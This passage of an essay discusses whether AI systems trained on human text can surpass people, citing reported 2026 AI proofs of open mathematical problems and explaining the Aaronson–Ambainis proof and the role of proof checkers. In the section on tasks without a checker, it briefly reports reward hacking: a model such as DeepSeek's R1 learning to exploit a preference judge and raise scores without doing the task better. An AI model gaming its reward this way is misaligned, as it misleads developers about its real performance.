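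The formula for the penalty helps reconcile the two sides. For one question taken alone, training only reweights answers the starting model could already give, as Yue and colleagues suspect. But the same parameters answer every question, so success on easy problems can raise p on harder ones. The reweighting can also compound if π₀ is periodically replaced with the current model, as the ProRL researchers did. If each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 55, an answer that starts with one chance in a million reaches about 90 percent after four rounds. In practice, the model would almost never sample that answer in the first round, so it would need easier problems, hints or partial credit to get started.

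The criticism that training only makes existing answers likelier is reasonable when the base model needs 64 attempts to find a correct answer, but it means very little when the base model would need more attempts than anyone could ever run. A language model gives every possible text some probability, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one, so with enough attempts its pass@k would approach 1 on every provable theorem. But if a proof takes 1,000 tokens and the model gives each right token a probability of one half, it would need about 2^1000 attempts. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave some probability to every brilliant move, but nobody concludes that it could already play Go.

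### Open problems solved in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score in July 2025 was about 5 percent. Open problems are a better test of whether a system can surpass people, because somebody already knew the answers to the FrontierMath problems.

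One of them concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, with a version in Lean. *OpenAI claims breakthrough on century-old Navier-Stokes maths problem* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had built on a programme started by two other mathematicians, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced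 a stronger result than OpenAI's, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Lean's mathematics library certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one, relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

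The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his post about the proof the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the result amazing but objected to the idea that AI had produced it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that Alpöge guided the work over months and argues that current AI could not have done it otherwise. That is a fair account of this proof, but human guidance explains much less of what OpenAI released in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine comparison cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

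*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the October release contained 372 results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a low success rate for a benchmark, but people had so far failed to solve these problems.

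A result from late November bears most directly on imitation. The best possible method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, while the method taught in schools takes roughly n^3. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω is 2, so a model that only repeated the prevailing expert opinion would have given that answer. OpenAI's system proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

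### How the Aaronson–Ambainis proof works

People have already understood one of these proofs well enough to explain it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture nearly two decades ago to find out when quantum computers have a large advantage. The most famous quantum algorithms exploit a hidden pattern in their input, but random strings of 0s and 1s almost never have such a pattern. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer answering a yes-or-no question about random strings needs at most polynomially more looks at the string than a quantum computer does.

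After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, of degree at most 2T. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup whose system found the proof, gives a small example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. It is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first. If it then assumes the average value of 0.1 for the last two terms, its estimate of f is off by at most 0.2. With a longer polynomial, it would keep reading the most influential remaining bit until little variation was left.

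This works only if there is always an influential bit to read. The conjecture is that such a bit always exists, with an influence of at least some fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. The best earlier lower bound for general polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree. The new proof gives a lower bound of v^(5/2)/d⁶, up to a constant factor. For a degree of 100, d⁶ is 10¹², while 2^d is about 10³⁰.

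The main tool in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) is the fractional certificate. For an input x, it gives every bit a weight of zero or more. For any other input y, the weights of the bits where x and y differ must add up to at least the difference between f(x) and f(y). Other researchers had already shown that a polynomial of degree d has certificates with a total weight of no more than about d². Nobody had shown that certificates with low total weight guarantee an influential bit in the way the conjecture required.

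The new inequality does this for functions whose value is always yes or no:

largest influence ≥ 4 × Y × N

Y is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, with the "no" inputs counted as zero. N is the same average with the "yes" inputs counted as zero instead. For example, if the function outputs the first bit, each certificate can put a weight of 1 on that bit. Y and N are both one half, and the inequality correctly gives an influence of 1.

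The proof applies it to a polynomial f by using the yes-or-no question of whether f(x) is above some threshold. Inputs with f(x) very close to the threshold then need extremely large certificates. Older results implied a weaker inequality based on the largest certificate, and a single such input could make that inequality useless. In the new inequality, a large certificate adds almost nothing to the average.

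Blanc and colleagues know of no earlier proof of the inequality, even for ordinary certificates, which are a simpler special case. The proof draws on work by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, who connected fractional certificates to the problem in 2023 and proposed a plan for solving it. But Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample to the plan's central conjecture, so the system could not have succeeded just by following the plan.

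PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Blanc and colleagues, who had settled a special case in August, then worked through the proof. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed the proof for these two reasons, although he had not yet understood it himself. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) has since given a simpler argument.

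The system proved this conjecture before specialists who had built their whole research programmes around it, and in that sense it was superhuman at a stated task. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. The proof extends existing ideas without replacing the framework they belong to, as a sceptic who follows Misra could point out, but the same is true of nearly all the theorems that mathematicians prove.

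### What the checker and the search contribute

These systems began with next-token prediction on human text and have now outperformed human experts on open problems. This disproves the broad claim that anything learned from human text must stay below the best humans. The narrower claim, that prediction alone cannot produce such performance, could still be true because none of these systems relied on prediction alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on checkable rewards as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. The 2026 systems also made many attempts or worked for days, often using Lean to reject false steps.

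Nobody outside the companies can say how much each part contributed. Aaronson does not know how much of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof to credit to PSI's research system and how much to the model inside it. A checker helps even without further training, because a model with a high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) can use it to find the successful attempt. A model that finds a proof once in 64 attempts is of little use if somebody has to read all 64, but with Lean it can submit only the one that works.

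Human text matters too, because a prover that started from random symbols would have almost nothing to learn from. Nobody has built a comparable prover that learned mathematics without human writing. On this point the evidence favours Patel over Sutton, since human text got these systems started and did not stop them from surpassing people.

### Tasks without a checker

The training works best where a program can recognise a right answer. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability", because reinforcement learning for reasoning has depended on tasks with objective answers. But many tasks can be tested. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote after the proof that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes making better AI.

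For questions whose answers can't be checked, one hope is that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. When they trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made that performance worse.

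Chess gives a rough idea of how far such gains extend to other subjects. Reasoning models did far better than other models in Kolasani and colleagues' chess tests, although this training usually focuses on mathematics and programming. But GPT-5.6-Sol was still far below a grandmaster in October 2026, the month of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results. The comparison is loose because those results came from a different, unreleased model. Reasoning trained mainly on other subjects has helped language models play chess, but it hasn't made them superhuman at it. Developers could also train models on chess itself, which has a perfect checker.

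Developers can also replace the checker with a judge, usually another language model that has learned what people prefer or that marks answers against a list of criteria. The reward then measures the judge's scores, and a model can learn to raise them without doing the task better. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because more steps with these rewards led the model to exploit the judge. A judge trained on human opinions also brings back a version of the ceiling, since it cannot reliably reward an answer whose merits people fail to see.

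The new proofs show the same gap inside mathematics. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can follow it. In a message that Aaronson quotes, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, wrote of OpenAI's proof, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Four people, rather than the system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, produced the readable account of that proof, with help from Anthropic's public models.
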